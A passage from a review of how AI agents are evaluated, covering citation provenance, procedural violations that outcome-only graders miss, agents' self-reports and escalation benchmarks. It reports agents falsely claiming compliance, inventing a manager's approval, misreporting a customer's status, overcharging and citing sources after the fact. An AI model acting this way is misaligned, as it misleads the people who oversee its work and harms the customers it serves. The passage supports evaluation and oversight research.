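Huang and colleagues then gave ten models 45 workpapers already filled in and asked them to correct any errors and leave sound work alone. Opus 5.5 improved them the most, raising the number that passed from 13 to 28. Every model raised the average, although some individual workpapers got worse. Review by a second AI therefore helps, but even the best reviewer in this test left 17 of the 45 below standard.

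The agents' notes were often hard to use. The agents wrote at length about how they had reached an answer but less clearly about what the evidence showed, and they often used sentence fragments. Audit rules require a file that an experienced outsider can understand, and extra detail can make a file harder to understand.

Even within one workbook, it can be hard to tell which source to trust. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests agents on 70 questions about professional workbooks and data files. In 24 of them, the agent must decide which tab, series or record governs the answer. For example, a summary total might leave out a row, or projections might sit next to confirmed figures. Gemini 4 Argon did best, meeting every criterion in 38.3% of attempts, but that score covers all 70 questions and several other difficulties, so it doesn't measure source choice alone. The AI grader scores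 only the written answer, not any files the agent creates, though it can open the workbook to check what the answer says. One published criterion requires the answer to name the sheet where the agent found the item, so a reviewer knows where to check it.

Charts have provenance too. If an agent types numbers straight into a chart, the chart looks right at first but won't update when someone corrects a cell in the table. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires agents to link new spreadsheet charts to ranges of cells. Its other tasks involve repairing a faulty chart or building a dashboard.

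The best model on the spreadsheet tasks, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 36.1 for creating charts, 48.0 for repairs and 35.3 for dashboards. People scored 80.8, 88.0 and 87.3, but this comparison is rough because ten people did only ten tasks in each area and marked one another's work. Inaccurate data accounted for more than half of the errors in new charts and 69% of those in repairs. The score for a new chart combines data accuracy with design and appearance, so readers cannot tell from it how many charts had working links to their cells.

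### A traceable score can still be a poor measure

A product can have nearly complete provenance and still be of doubtful use. *AWARE-FX* (Wang, 2026), from the University of Nottingham, scores 24,909 annual reports of Hong Kong companies on their disclosures about hedging, which means protecting the business against changes in exchange rates and other prices. A ledger records the report, page, passage, rule and model output that contributed to each score, so an analyst who doubts a score can go straight to the sentences behind it.

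The software sometimes misinterpreted those sentences. Wang read 300 passages, including 140 that the software had marked as positive evidence of hedging, and agreed on 108 of the 140. For currency derivatives, the software found only half of the 54 passages that Wang identified. An analyst can't use a ledger to find evidence that the software missed. A score of zero might mean that the company disclosed nothing, or that the software failed to read a table.

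The extra machinery didn't clearly improve accuracy either. On the broad question of whether a passage is evidence of hedging, a list of terms with rules for negation scored 0.815 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a trained language model scored 0.786. The 300 labels come from one person, so both figures are uncertain. Wang says that traceability does not establish that the classifications are valid, and did not measure whether the system saves analysts time. A researcher could test this by giving analysts the same questions with and without the ledger and comparing their errors and hours.

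### Links that benchmarks leave out

Provenance records also differ in how far a reviewer can trust them. Wang and colleagues sort the links in an agent's history by origin. The software around the agent records *instrumented* links automatically, for example by logging that the agent opened a file. A person or a model adds *inferred* links afterwards, for example by judging that a passage supports a claim. The agent reports *declared* links itself. A citation is a declared link, the weakest kind, because nothing guarantees that the agent used the source or that the source supports the claim.

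The survey catalogues 25 benchmark entries and finds none that covers the whole chain from evidence through tool calls and memory to the final result. Four entries fully label whether evidence supports a claim but don't cover tool calls. Twelve fully label tool calls, but none of these fully labels evidence. The first kind of benchmark could show that a Bulletin contains the monthly figures in a memo, and the second that an agent called the calculator correctly, but neither would show that the agent entered the Bulletin's figures into the calculator.

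The catalogue was built by following citations from 15 starting works, and the benchmarks were rated without an independent second coder, so something may have been missed. It does not include BankerToolBench, FinancialAuditBench or DV-World. The first two grade finished files, so they would not fill this gap.

Nobody has settled how to score a complete history. To measure whether a log is complete, a tester has to know what it omits, which in practice means running the agent in software that records everything. Two experts may also draw different but defensible histories of the same run, for instance because they disagree about whether a page that the agent read but did not need is one of its sources. Consistency over time is easier to score, because a program can look for contradictions within the record, such as an agent using certificate C-201 after C-201A had replaced it.

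Wang and colleagues also found no reports of logs protected against later changes among the systems they reviewed. Without that protection, an outside reviewer has to trust the company that holds the log not to have changed it.

### Citations added after the answer

An agent could pass most of these checks by answering from memory and then looking for sources that agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation *faithful* only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. In the paper's example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that confirms it, so the citation is correct but unfaithful. If the page merely mentioned Berlin, the citation would be incorrect as well.

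Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an ordinary model with three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and one agent's were slightly less faithful, as one would expect if the reward depends only on the answer. The experiments ran on free computing services, so the rate for today's largest models could be quite different.

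An unfaithful citation may do no harm when a reviewer has only one figure to check. If the Bulletin gives the figure, the reviewer can confirm it there, even if the agent got it from somewhere else. The citation's faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next hundred documents, because an agent that answers from memory will do well on widely quoted figures but badly on a private ledger or a Bulletin that revises those figures.

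Tests differ in whether they can expose the habit:

| Test | Can it reveal a citation added afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Change the figure in the source and rerun the agent | Yes, if the agent still gives the old figure and cites the changed page |
| Remove the source and rerun | Yes, if the answer stays the same |
| Plant two sources that disagree | Yes, if the answer follows one and the citation leads to the other |
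| Recompute the result from the cited figures | Only if they do not produce the result |
| Read the trajectory | Only if the agent never opened the page, or opened it after answering |
| Open the link and compare it with the claim | No |
| Ask the agent how it found the answer | No, since its reply is another declared link |

Changing or removing a source is a form of what Wang and colleagues call ablation and replay, and it requires a new run for each link tested. Agents vary from run to run, so a tester should repeat both versions several times. The answer may also stay the same even though the agent used the source, for example if it read two Bulletins that give the same total and only one was changed. A rerun is evidence of how the agent usually works, but it doesn't prove how the agent produced the memo under review.

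Recomputation is still worth doing because it catches bad arithmetic and invented intermediate figures, which even a faithful agent can produce. But it would also succeed if an agent remembered the correct total for 1953 and then found twelve monthly figures that add up to it. A planted conflict would reveal more. The tester could supply an original Bulletin and a later revision, ask for the revised total, and check that the answer and the citation both come from the revision.

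## Controlled tests of procedure: right results reached the wrong way

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation that she says she made this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should look up the booking date first, but it cancels without checking. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct, and a grader that inspects only the final state gives full marks. If she had booked last week, the cancellation would have broken the policy.

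Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, use this case to show that the final state of the database can't reveal whether the agent looked something up, because a lookup changes nothing there. Many rules concern steps like this. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 43 requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, 29 of which depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

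### Comparing what the agent saw, said and did

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) proposes Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which divides an agent's actions into three kinds: reading (retrieving information), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending a message). Four checks then compare these actions with the policy and with the information the agent retrieved.

Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires the agent to look up the order first. A customer returns a kettle that arrived 12 days ago, and the agent correctly refunds $40. The table simplifies the paper's notation. P is the policy, A is what the agent did, S is what it said, and D is the data it had retrieved by that point. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in" and ↔ means "matches".

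| Check | In symbols | In words | How the refund could fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | A satisfies P | The agent's actions follow the policy | It never looks up the delivery date |
| Policy faithfulness | Policy claims in S ⊆ P | What it says about the policy is true | It tells the customer the limit is 60 days |
| Execution consistency | Action claims in S ↔ A | What it says it did matches what it did | It says it has emailed a return label but sends nothing |
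| Data faithfulness | Data in S ⊆ D | The facts it reports come from data it has retrieved | It says that $45 is on its way |

All four failures leave the same correct $40 refund in the database. D includes only what the agent has already retrieved, so an agent that guesses "$40" before opening the order fails the data faithfulness check even though the guess is right.

Each check scores 1 if it holds throughout the run and 0 if it fails anywhere. Cao and colleagues add two checks on the conversation: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered their questions. They multiply the benchmark's own verdict by all six scores, so a single zero disqualifies the run. A run that the benchmark counts as a success but fails any of the six checks is a *corrupt success*.

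### How many successes survive

Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with four trials per task. They report reliability as pass^k, the chance that k trials of the same task all succeed. If c of n trials succeeded, a task's pass^k is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The benchmark averages this over tasks.

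Suppose two agents each try four tasks four times, and each succeeds in 12 of its 16 trials. The first succeeds every time on three tasks and never on the fourth, so its pass^4 is 75%. The second succeeds in three of its four trials on every task, so its pass^4 is zero. Its pass^2 is 50%, because both trials succeed in three of the six possible pairs on each task.

| Model and domain | Success rate | After disqualification | Pass^4 | Pass^4 after disqualification |
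|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Disqualification removed about 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of Mistral's in the airline domain. It also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral beat Kimi on the ordinary score but fell behind it after disqualification.

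The figures in the last column look alarmingly low partly because they require all four runs of a task to succeed. GPT-5 completed 58% of its retail runs with no violation. If every run had the same independent 58% chance, all four would succeed only 11% of the time. The observed rate is higher, at 24%, because the failures cluster on certain tasks.

Some of the violations would matter a great deal to a customer. Mistral quoted one customer $69 for an upgrade, got his agreement and charged him $209. The benchmark gave full marks because the upgrade was right. In another run, a customer falsely said she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as "regular", but transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. GPT-5 had changed nothing in the database, so the benchmark counted this as a success too. The colleague would have had good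 reason to believe the summary and offer the customer compensation she wasn't entitled to.

### Trivial and serious violations

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks whether an agent followed its own instructions. A language model turns the instructions into a list of checkable rules, and further model calls compare the log of a run with those rules. For one airline run, the list had 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps. Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by three older models. In 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score (83%), the agent broke at least one rule.

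Most of Claude's violations were harmless. The instructions forbid the agent to write to the customer and use a tool in the same message. Claude did so in 128 of its 140 runs, which accounts for 449 of the 723 violations. A manager choosing a model by its step-order score would have picked o4-mini, which never broke this rule but changed accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity, a security failure no other model had.

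One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask what would have happened if the facts had been less favourable. If an agent skips the identity check, an impostor can get into the account. Claude also did arithmetic without the required calculator, so any mistake would have gone straight to the customer. Saying "I'll cancel that now" while sending the cancellation does no harm in any of these cases, unless the message announces a success the tool has not yet confirmed.

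Rabinovich and colleagues count only one kind of serious violation, in which an agent makes a change without first getting information the policy requires. They turn the policy into code, run it on each change the agent made, and note what the code has to look up. They then search the log before that change for the same lookup or an equivalent one. Across six models, 8–17% of the runs that changed data reached the right final state with a required lookup missing.

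These rates differ from the 27–78% and the 83% mainly because the three papers count different things, so the figures don't contradict each other. A reader who sees only "procedural violation" in a headline can't tell which of these things was counted.

### How far to trust the counts

GPT-5 judged all of Cao and colleagues' runs, including its own, and had the best results. To address concerns about the judge, the researchers checked its judgments by hand. They confirmed 134 of 150 randomly sampled judgments and, after reading all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain, upheld 124. Removing the mistakes would lower GPT-5's corrupt-success rate in that domain only from about 27% to 25%, and Mistral's from 78% to about 74%.

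False alarms are therefore a small problem, but reading the disqualified runs can't show what the judge missed. If GPT-5, as the judge, passed runs of its own that it should have disqualified, its true rate is higher than 27% and the comparison with the other two models is unfair. A hand check of the GPT-5 runs that passed would help settle this.

Replacing the judge with code doesn't remove the problem. Rabinovich or a co-author labelled about 400 runs by hand and found that 7% were missing lookups. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly, but code written by GPT-5.1 Codex failed to detect lookups that were in the log and put the rate at 17–20%.

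The benchmark's own checks can also conflict. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could make the booking. The task's written conditions would have allowed the booking, since they only forbade cancelling or changing the old ticket. But the benchmark also compares the whole database with a reference, and any new booking would have failed that comparison. The run passed only because it ended too early, and the judge then faulted GPT-5 for not booking.

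Sometimes it isn't clear what the policy forbids. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. *Soteria* calls this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But the final database matched τ²-bench's reference, which suggests that the benchmark's designers expected the upgrade.

Strict disqualification also treats minor and serious violations alike. Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades, an omission that counts as much as overcharging someone by $140. Cao and colleagues concede this and suggest weighting violations by risk. AgentPex uses weights, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that one mistake can lose points twice if it breaks two overlapping rules. They also warn that developers who receive an alert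 for every stylistic slip will stop reading the alerts.

### Results from newer models

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the policy most often prescribes an order of steps. Two of the three researchers separately listed the steps each task required, then reconciled their lists. Among runs with the right outcome, the agent satisfied 86.4% of the individual checks on average, but only 35.4% of those runs satisfied every check. Of all 160 runs, 28 had both a correct outcome and a correct procedure.

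A second model reduced the problem by tracking the agent's place in the procedure and giving it the next unmet step. With this help, 56.2% of runs got both the result and the procedure right. A guard that checked only commands that change data did not help, probably because many of the telecom steps are questions and instructions to the customer.

Other recent tests give lower rates for narrower kinds of violation. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an AI judge found that agents on τ²-bench executed a command that broke the policy in 9.7% of runs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to 11 models and found that 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made an unauthorised change. Without the deliberately ambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

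Most of the tasks can be completed without breaking the rules. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), at least one run finished within its permissions on 86% of tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that when a guard blocked a forbidden action in an airline run, the agent still completed the task in 52 of 68 cases.

A run that contains errors doesn't necessarily violate policy, either. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, used fixed rules to find the first command in each run that the software could not validly execute. In one set-up on a general tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 94% of runs, and about half of those successes came after an invalid command. For example, an agent might try to delete a contact without the required identifier, get an error and then look up the identifier. This wastes a step but breaks no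 policy. Conversely, an agent can refund the wrong person using only valid commands.

### The full log or the agent's own account

Drug manufacturers have to rely heavily on deviation records because nobody logs every movement in a plant. Software can log everything an AI agent reads, writes and sends, so a reviewer can choose between that log (the trajectory) and a deviation record in the work product.

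The trajectory is worth reviewing because it contains the evidence. All of the studies above needed it, and the Gold member summary looks fine when read without it. But trajectories are long. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) used one set of office-style runs with a median length of 27,800 tokens, roughly a 20,000-word document. A person can't read that much for every task, but a model can. AgentPex took a little over two minutes and cost about two cents per run.

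A deviation record might take a minute to read, but the agent under review writes it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested how 12 open-weight models report their own violations. In each of their 97 workplace scenarios, the agent could finish the task only by breaking a rule, and the right course was to stop and report back. An AI judge read the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent broke the rule:

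| What the final report did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely reported compliance | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation without a justification | 24 |
| Left the action out | 2 |

Only 67 of the 178 reports, or 38%, disclosed the violation. The models varied widely. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 runs, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in 10. The sample included up to ten cases per model and type of task, so it doesn't show the rate in ordinary work. These were general final reports, and agents might be more candid if they had to list each departure from the rules on a form. Still, a reviewer who relied on these reports alone would have missed most of the violations.

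A separate model could write the record instead. Nagarajan and colleagues had one model read each trajectory and write a short factual account, without knowing which rules would be checked later. A second model then judged the run from that account alone. It did at least as well as the same model reading the full trajectory on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four. Checking eight rules this way used about a fifth as many tokens as checking them against the full trajectory, but checking only one rule used slightly more.

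The accounts lost evidence when tool outputs were long or when the rule concerned the content of a message. They also failed when they did not record who took each action. On rules that combined several facts, the reader scored 0.777 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it still made many mistakes. A short account can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the organisation has to keep the log.

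### A record that someone can check against the log

If the log is available, a deviation record doesn't have to persuade the reviewer by itself. It has to make claims that the reviewer can quickly compare with something the agent did not write. The failures in these studies suggest what to include:

| The record gives | The reviewer compares it with | What this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, its version and the step it applies to | The written procedure | An action that the agent describes but does not call a deviation |
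| The number of the command that departed from the rule | That line of the log | A false account of what the agent did |
| What the agent knew at the time, and from which lookup | Earlier lines of the log | A lookup that came too late or never |
| The reason for the departure | The instructions and error messages in the log | An excuse that does not fit the events |
| The effect, with old and new values and totals across related actions | The final state | A wrong amount, or a large payment split into small ones |
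| Any approval, with its location | The approver's own message | An invented approval |
| An entry for every mandatory step and every change to data | An automatic count from the log | A deviation that the agent left out |

The totals matter because each step can be allowed even when the combined result is not. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this problem in chains of AI agents. For example, if refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, two $60 refunds for the same order would each look fine when recorded separately, even though they total $120.

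The last row protects best against dishonesty. Software can check that a list of all steps and changes is complete by counting them, but there is no such check for a list of deviations. Software can also write most of the full list, so the agent has to supply only the reasons.

Suppose the agent in the kettle case had issued the refund before checking the delivery date. Its record could read:

> Step 2 of refund procedure version 7 requires checking the delivery date before any refund. I read the steps in the wrong order, so I issued the $40 refund in command 3 and checked the date in command 4. The kettle arrived 12 days ago, which is within the 30-day refund limit. Nobody approved the departure from the procedure. Commands 1 and 2 identified the customer and found the order. Only command 3 changed data.

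A reviewer can check this by reading four lines of the log. "Refund issued in line with policy" would have been shorter, but the reviewer would have had to read the whole run to find out it was false.

Reviewers can easily overlook where an approval is recorded. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a regulatory return still needed the finance chief's signature. Muse Glimmer 30B added a note to the system that he had approved it "offline via email", submitted the return and reported the approval as fact. There was no such email, as a reviewer would discover by asking for it. But a grader that trusts the database over the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, could accept the note as evidence.

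## Controlled tests of escalation and handoff

In the regulatory return case, the agent should have stopped and asked the finance chief to sign. Ordinary benchmarks rarely test this, because their instructions are complete and their software works. In several studies from 2026, researchers withheld something the agent needed or interrupted it partway, then recorded whether it asked for help or how well another agent could take over.

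### Asking about missing information

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 300 tasks that models could usually solve, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Annotators added three to five *blockers* to each task, gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

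The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model compares each question with the task's blockers and supplies the missing fact only if the question targets one of them. Most blockers become apparent only during the work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The benchmark's main measure, *Ask-F1*, combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and its precision is 4 out of 50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

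Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.145, or 14.5%

With an ordinary average, the score would be 44%, so an agent could do fairly well by asking about everything. If the agent had found the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

In the April results, a model solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model and domain | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
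|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
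| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent must resolve every blocker to succeed, which is why the solved rates fell so far. The two GPT models rarely asked for help and missed most of the blockers. Gemini found many of the blockers on the SQL tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there were irrelevant. Opus sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

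Ask-F1 scores need careful interpretation. Opus had the lowest Ask-F1 on the software tasks but solved the most tasks. A sensible question counts as irrelevant if it concerns something the annotators didn't list. In many offices, a missed blocker also does far more harm than a wasted question, so a manager there should look at recall first.

Newer models do much better. In early December, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. These scores are apparently percentages of tasks solved. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard, but its two results in the April paper average about 24%, so the test conditions may have changed in between.

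Developers can also train models to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that addressed a blocker and penalised it slightly for irrelevant ones. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

### Recognising a dead end

Sometimes an agent needs someone to do more than answer a question, such as restore access to a folder. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the ImpasseBench benchmark from 102 program-repair tasks. They added one of twelve faults to the software environment each time and gave the agent 80 steps. They tested eight models in 19,371 runs, including some on the original tasks without a fault.

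The right response depends on the fault. Six of the faults need outside help. Another three prevent testing but still allow a repair, so the agent should save the repair and report it as unverified. Two more clear up if the agent retries. In the remaining case, the bug is already gone, and the agent should report that.

A single error message doesn't show which kind of fault the agent has met. For each lasting fault, Chen and colleagues specified what evidence an agent needs, and software marked the first step in each run at which the agent had seen all of it. For example, if the agent can't write to a folder, it needs to see both a refused edit and a sign that it can't change the permissions itself. If the connection to the environment fails, the agent needs to see three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two.

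An agent makes a *premature handoff* if it stops before this step or gives up on a temporary fault without retrying. It shows *over-persistence* if it needs outside help but keeps working after this step. The exact step is somewhat arbitrary, since an agent can't know that a fourth attempt at a connection will fail, but dozens of further attempts are much harder to defend.

When outside help was needed, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about seven and a half steps on average. Yet 33.5% of runs used up the whole budget, and agents made an average of 38.9 more tool calls after they had enough evidence. They could have stopped honestly by ending the task and marking the work as unverified.

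Chen and colleagues then gave the agents an explicit tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it. They compared pairs of runs, one with the tool and one without, in which the agent had sufficient evidence both times. Budget exhaustion fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of later tool calls fell to 17.5. The share of runs containing a request the benchmark classes as unsafe fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The agents received the tool and the instructions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

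The benefit varied a lot between models. Kimi K2.5's rate of budget exhaustion fell by 73 percentage points, while Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that needed outside help. Qwen usually stopped early and marked its work as unverified, which was honest but didn't prompt anyone to fix the fault.

Chen and colleagues gave Qwen a monitor that detected the telltale pattern of errors, then sent the agent a reminder and a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks with five of the faults, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. After each accepted escalation, a script removed the fault and let the agent continue. The share of runs ending in a successful repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Timely escalation can therefore get more work done, at least when help arrives immediately.

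The escalation tool also caused a few premature handoffs. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent escalated without saving any repair, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra.

### What the tickets left out

Each escalation in the main experiment produced a ticket for the person who would take over. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of these tickets on four points: the blocker, the agent's progress, the help it requested, and the condition for resuming work. It also judged whether the recipient had enough information to begin.

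Of the tickets, 74.1% were rated sufficient and the other 25.9% partial. Agents fully specified the blocker in 99.7% of tickets, the help needed in almost all, and the condition for resuming in 99.6%. But in 35.7% of tickets, they didn't fully describe their progress, meaning what they had finished, what remained and what they had tested. This problem affected 97.3% of the tickets rated partial.

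The form probably contributed, because it had fields for the evidence, the attempted fixes, the requested action and the condition for resuming, but none for completed work. Chen and colleagues recommend that escalation tools ask for saved changes, unfinished work and test results.

Suppose the hospital's accounts agent has 40 supplier addresses to update, and the register becomes read-only partway through. A poor ticket might read:

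> The supplier register is read-only, and saving an address fails with "permission denied". Please give the accounts agent write access. I can continue once a test save works.

This is all a system administrator needs to repair the access. But a clerk who has to finish the job would need to compare all 40 letters with the register to find out where the agent stopped. The repaired ticket adds the missing progress:

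> The supplier register became read-only at 11:20, and saving an address now fails with "permission denied". I had saved 26 of the 40 changes and checked 20 of those against the suppliers' letters. The 27th, for Norwood Linen, failed, so the register still has the old address. I have not started the last 13. The attached list gives the status of every supplier. Could you give the accounts agent write access? I can continue once a test save works, and I will check the six unchecked entries first.

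The ratings are weaker evidence than the counts of steps and tool calls. Terra rated 92.1% of its own tickets sufficient, the highest share for any model, and 52.7% of Kimi's. Terra was not told which model wrote each ticket, but it may still favour tickets written in its own style. It was also given only the task and the ticket, so a ticket that reported invented progress could have received full marks. Nobody has measured how often people would agree with these ratings.

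### When a stop turns into a suggestion

Even a good escalation can be weakened when another agent summarises it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied workflows in which one model call reviews a request, another writes a handoff, and a third chooses an action without seeing the full policy. In their example, the reviewer finds that a summary for a vendor still needs security approval. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the last agent asks to send the summary.

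Sun and colleagues break a blocker into four parts: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. They ran 64 handoffs, most of which had lost some of this information, through two set-ups each. Agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs. When the researchers restored all four parts, no agent chose a forbidden action.

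The instruction to stop mattered most. Agents still chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs when the researchers restored everything except that instruction, but in none when they left out any one of the other parts. In a separate comparison, the rate was 73.4% when they added only the unmet condition and zero when they added only the instruction to stop.

These rates come from invented tasks. The researchers also told the agents that an explicit blocker was binding and a caveat was not, which probably enlarged the difference. An agent using its own judgment might stop at a strongly worded caveat. Agents can act correctly despite a bad handoff. When a prompt told them to check authorisation, agents given the same damaged handoffs chose forbidden actions in only 1.6% of runs, so a tester who looked only at the final action would have missed the damage.

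A full escalation record needs these four parts, the agent's progress, and the time and result of the referral. For the supplier that asked for payment within 14 days, it could contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Stop | Do not change the payment terms |
| Reason and evidence | The letter asks for 14 days, but a clerk has no authority over payment terms |
| Condition for continuing | Written approval of the 14-day terms |
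| Who can decide | The finance manager |
| What may continue | Payments on the existing 30-day terms |
| Progress | New address saved and checked against the letter; terms unchanged |
| Time and result | Sent at 10:15; no reply by 16:00 |

### Waiting for the client or claiming to be finished

Graphic designers often need a client's decision before they can continue, so a missing file isn't always a failure. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested two AI systems on 35 design briefs under 43 conditions, with scripted client feedback. The systems were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5.

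Pan and Wang use three layers of evidence. *Structural* evidence covers whether the right files exist, open properly, and have the required format, size and version. *Semantic* evidence covers whether the designer made the requested changes and left the protected parts alone. *Workflow and handoff* evidence covers whether the output is final, intermediate, or dependent on the client.

Both systems finished 28 of the 32 main conditions, and all of these products received full structural credit. However, an AI judge found that 11 of Astra's products and 5 of Claude's violated at least one requirement. No design expert has confirmed these violations, and the systems had different tools, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking the models.

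The third layer separates a *declared client dependency*, in which the agent reports that it can't continue without something from the client, from a *completion claim*, in which it reports that the work is done. In one condition, neither system produced the revised image the client had requested, but both reported this and asked the client for a decision. A grader that only checks for the file would treat these reports the same as false claims to have finished. The client, however, can respond to a request for a decision, whereas a false claim would leave them believing that the image exists.

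An agent may declare a dependency when it doesn't need to wait, asking an unnecessary question to avoid difficult work. The test script can also be at fault, as in another condition where the client's feedback referred to an earlier version that neither system had produced. A reviewer needs to be able to inspect the brief, the feedback and the files to decide whether a pause was justified.

The AI judge could not make this distinction because it didn't receive the systems' final messages. Pan and Wang made it by reading selected cases themselves, so they have no overall rate of false completion claims. Software could help by recording the agent's status separately from its files. Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, requires that a deliberate decision not to proceed look different from silence, a timeout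 or a failure.

### What the receiver gains

The ratings of ImpasseBench tickets don't show that anyone worked better from a good ticket than from a poor one. Even in the follow-up with Qwen, the same script removed the fault after every accepted escalation, however well the agent had described its progress.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested the receiver directly. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and gave the unfinished code to a second agent. Sometimes the second agent received only the code. Otherwise it also got the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The table shows the range of results for three receiving models, compared with receiving only the code:

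| Added information | Change in median actions and tool results | Change in tasks solved, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | −57% to −59% | +6.1 to +14.9 |
| Free-form summary | −30% to −46% | +1.7 to +9.4 |
| Structured note | −20% to −44% | +1.1 to +10.5 |

The notes clearly saved work, but they significantly increased the number of solved tasks for only one of the three models. Structured notes, which covered changed files, test results, remaining uncertainties and the risk of undoing changes, did no better overall than free-form summaries. The full log helped most, though it made the receiver's first prompt about nine times as long as a note did.

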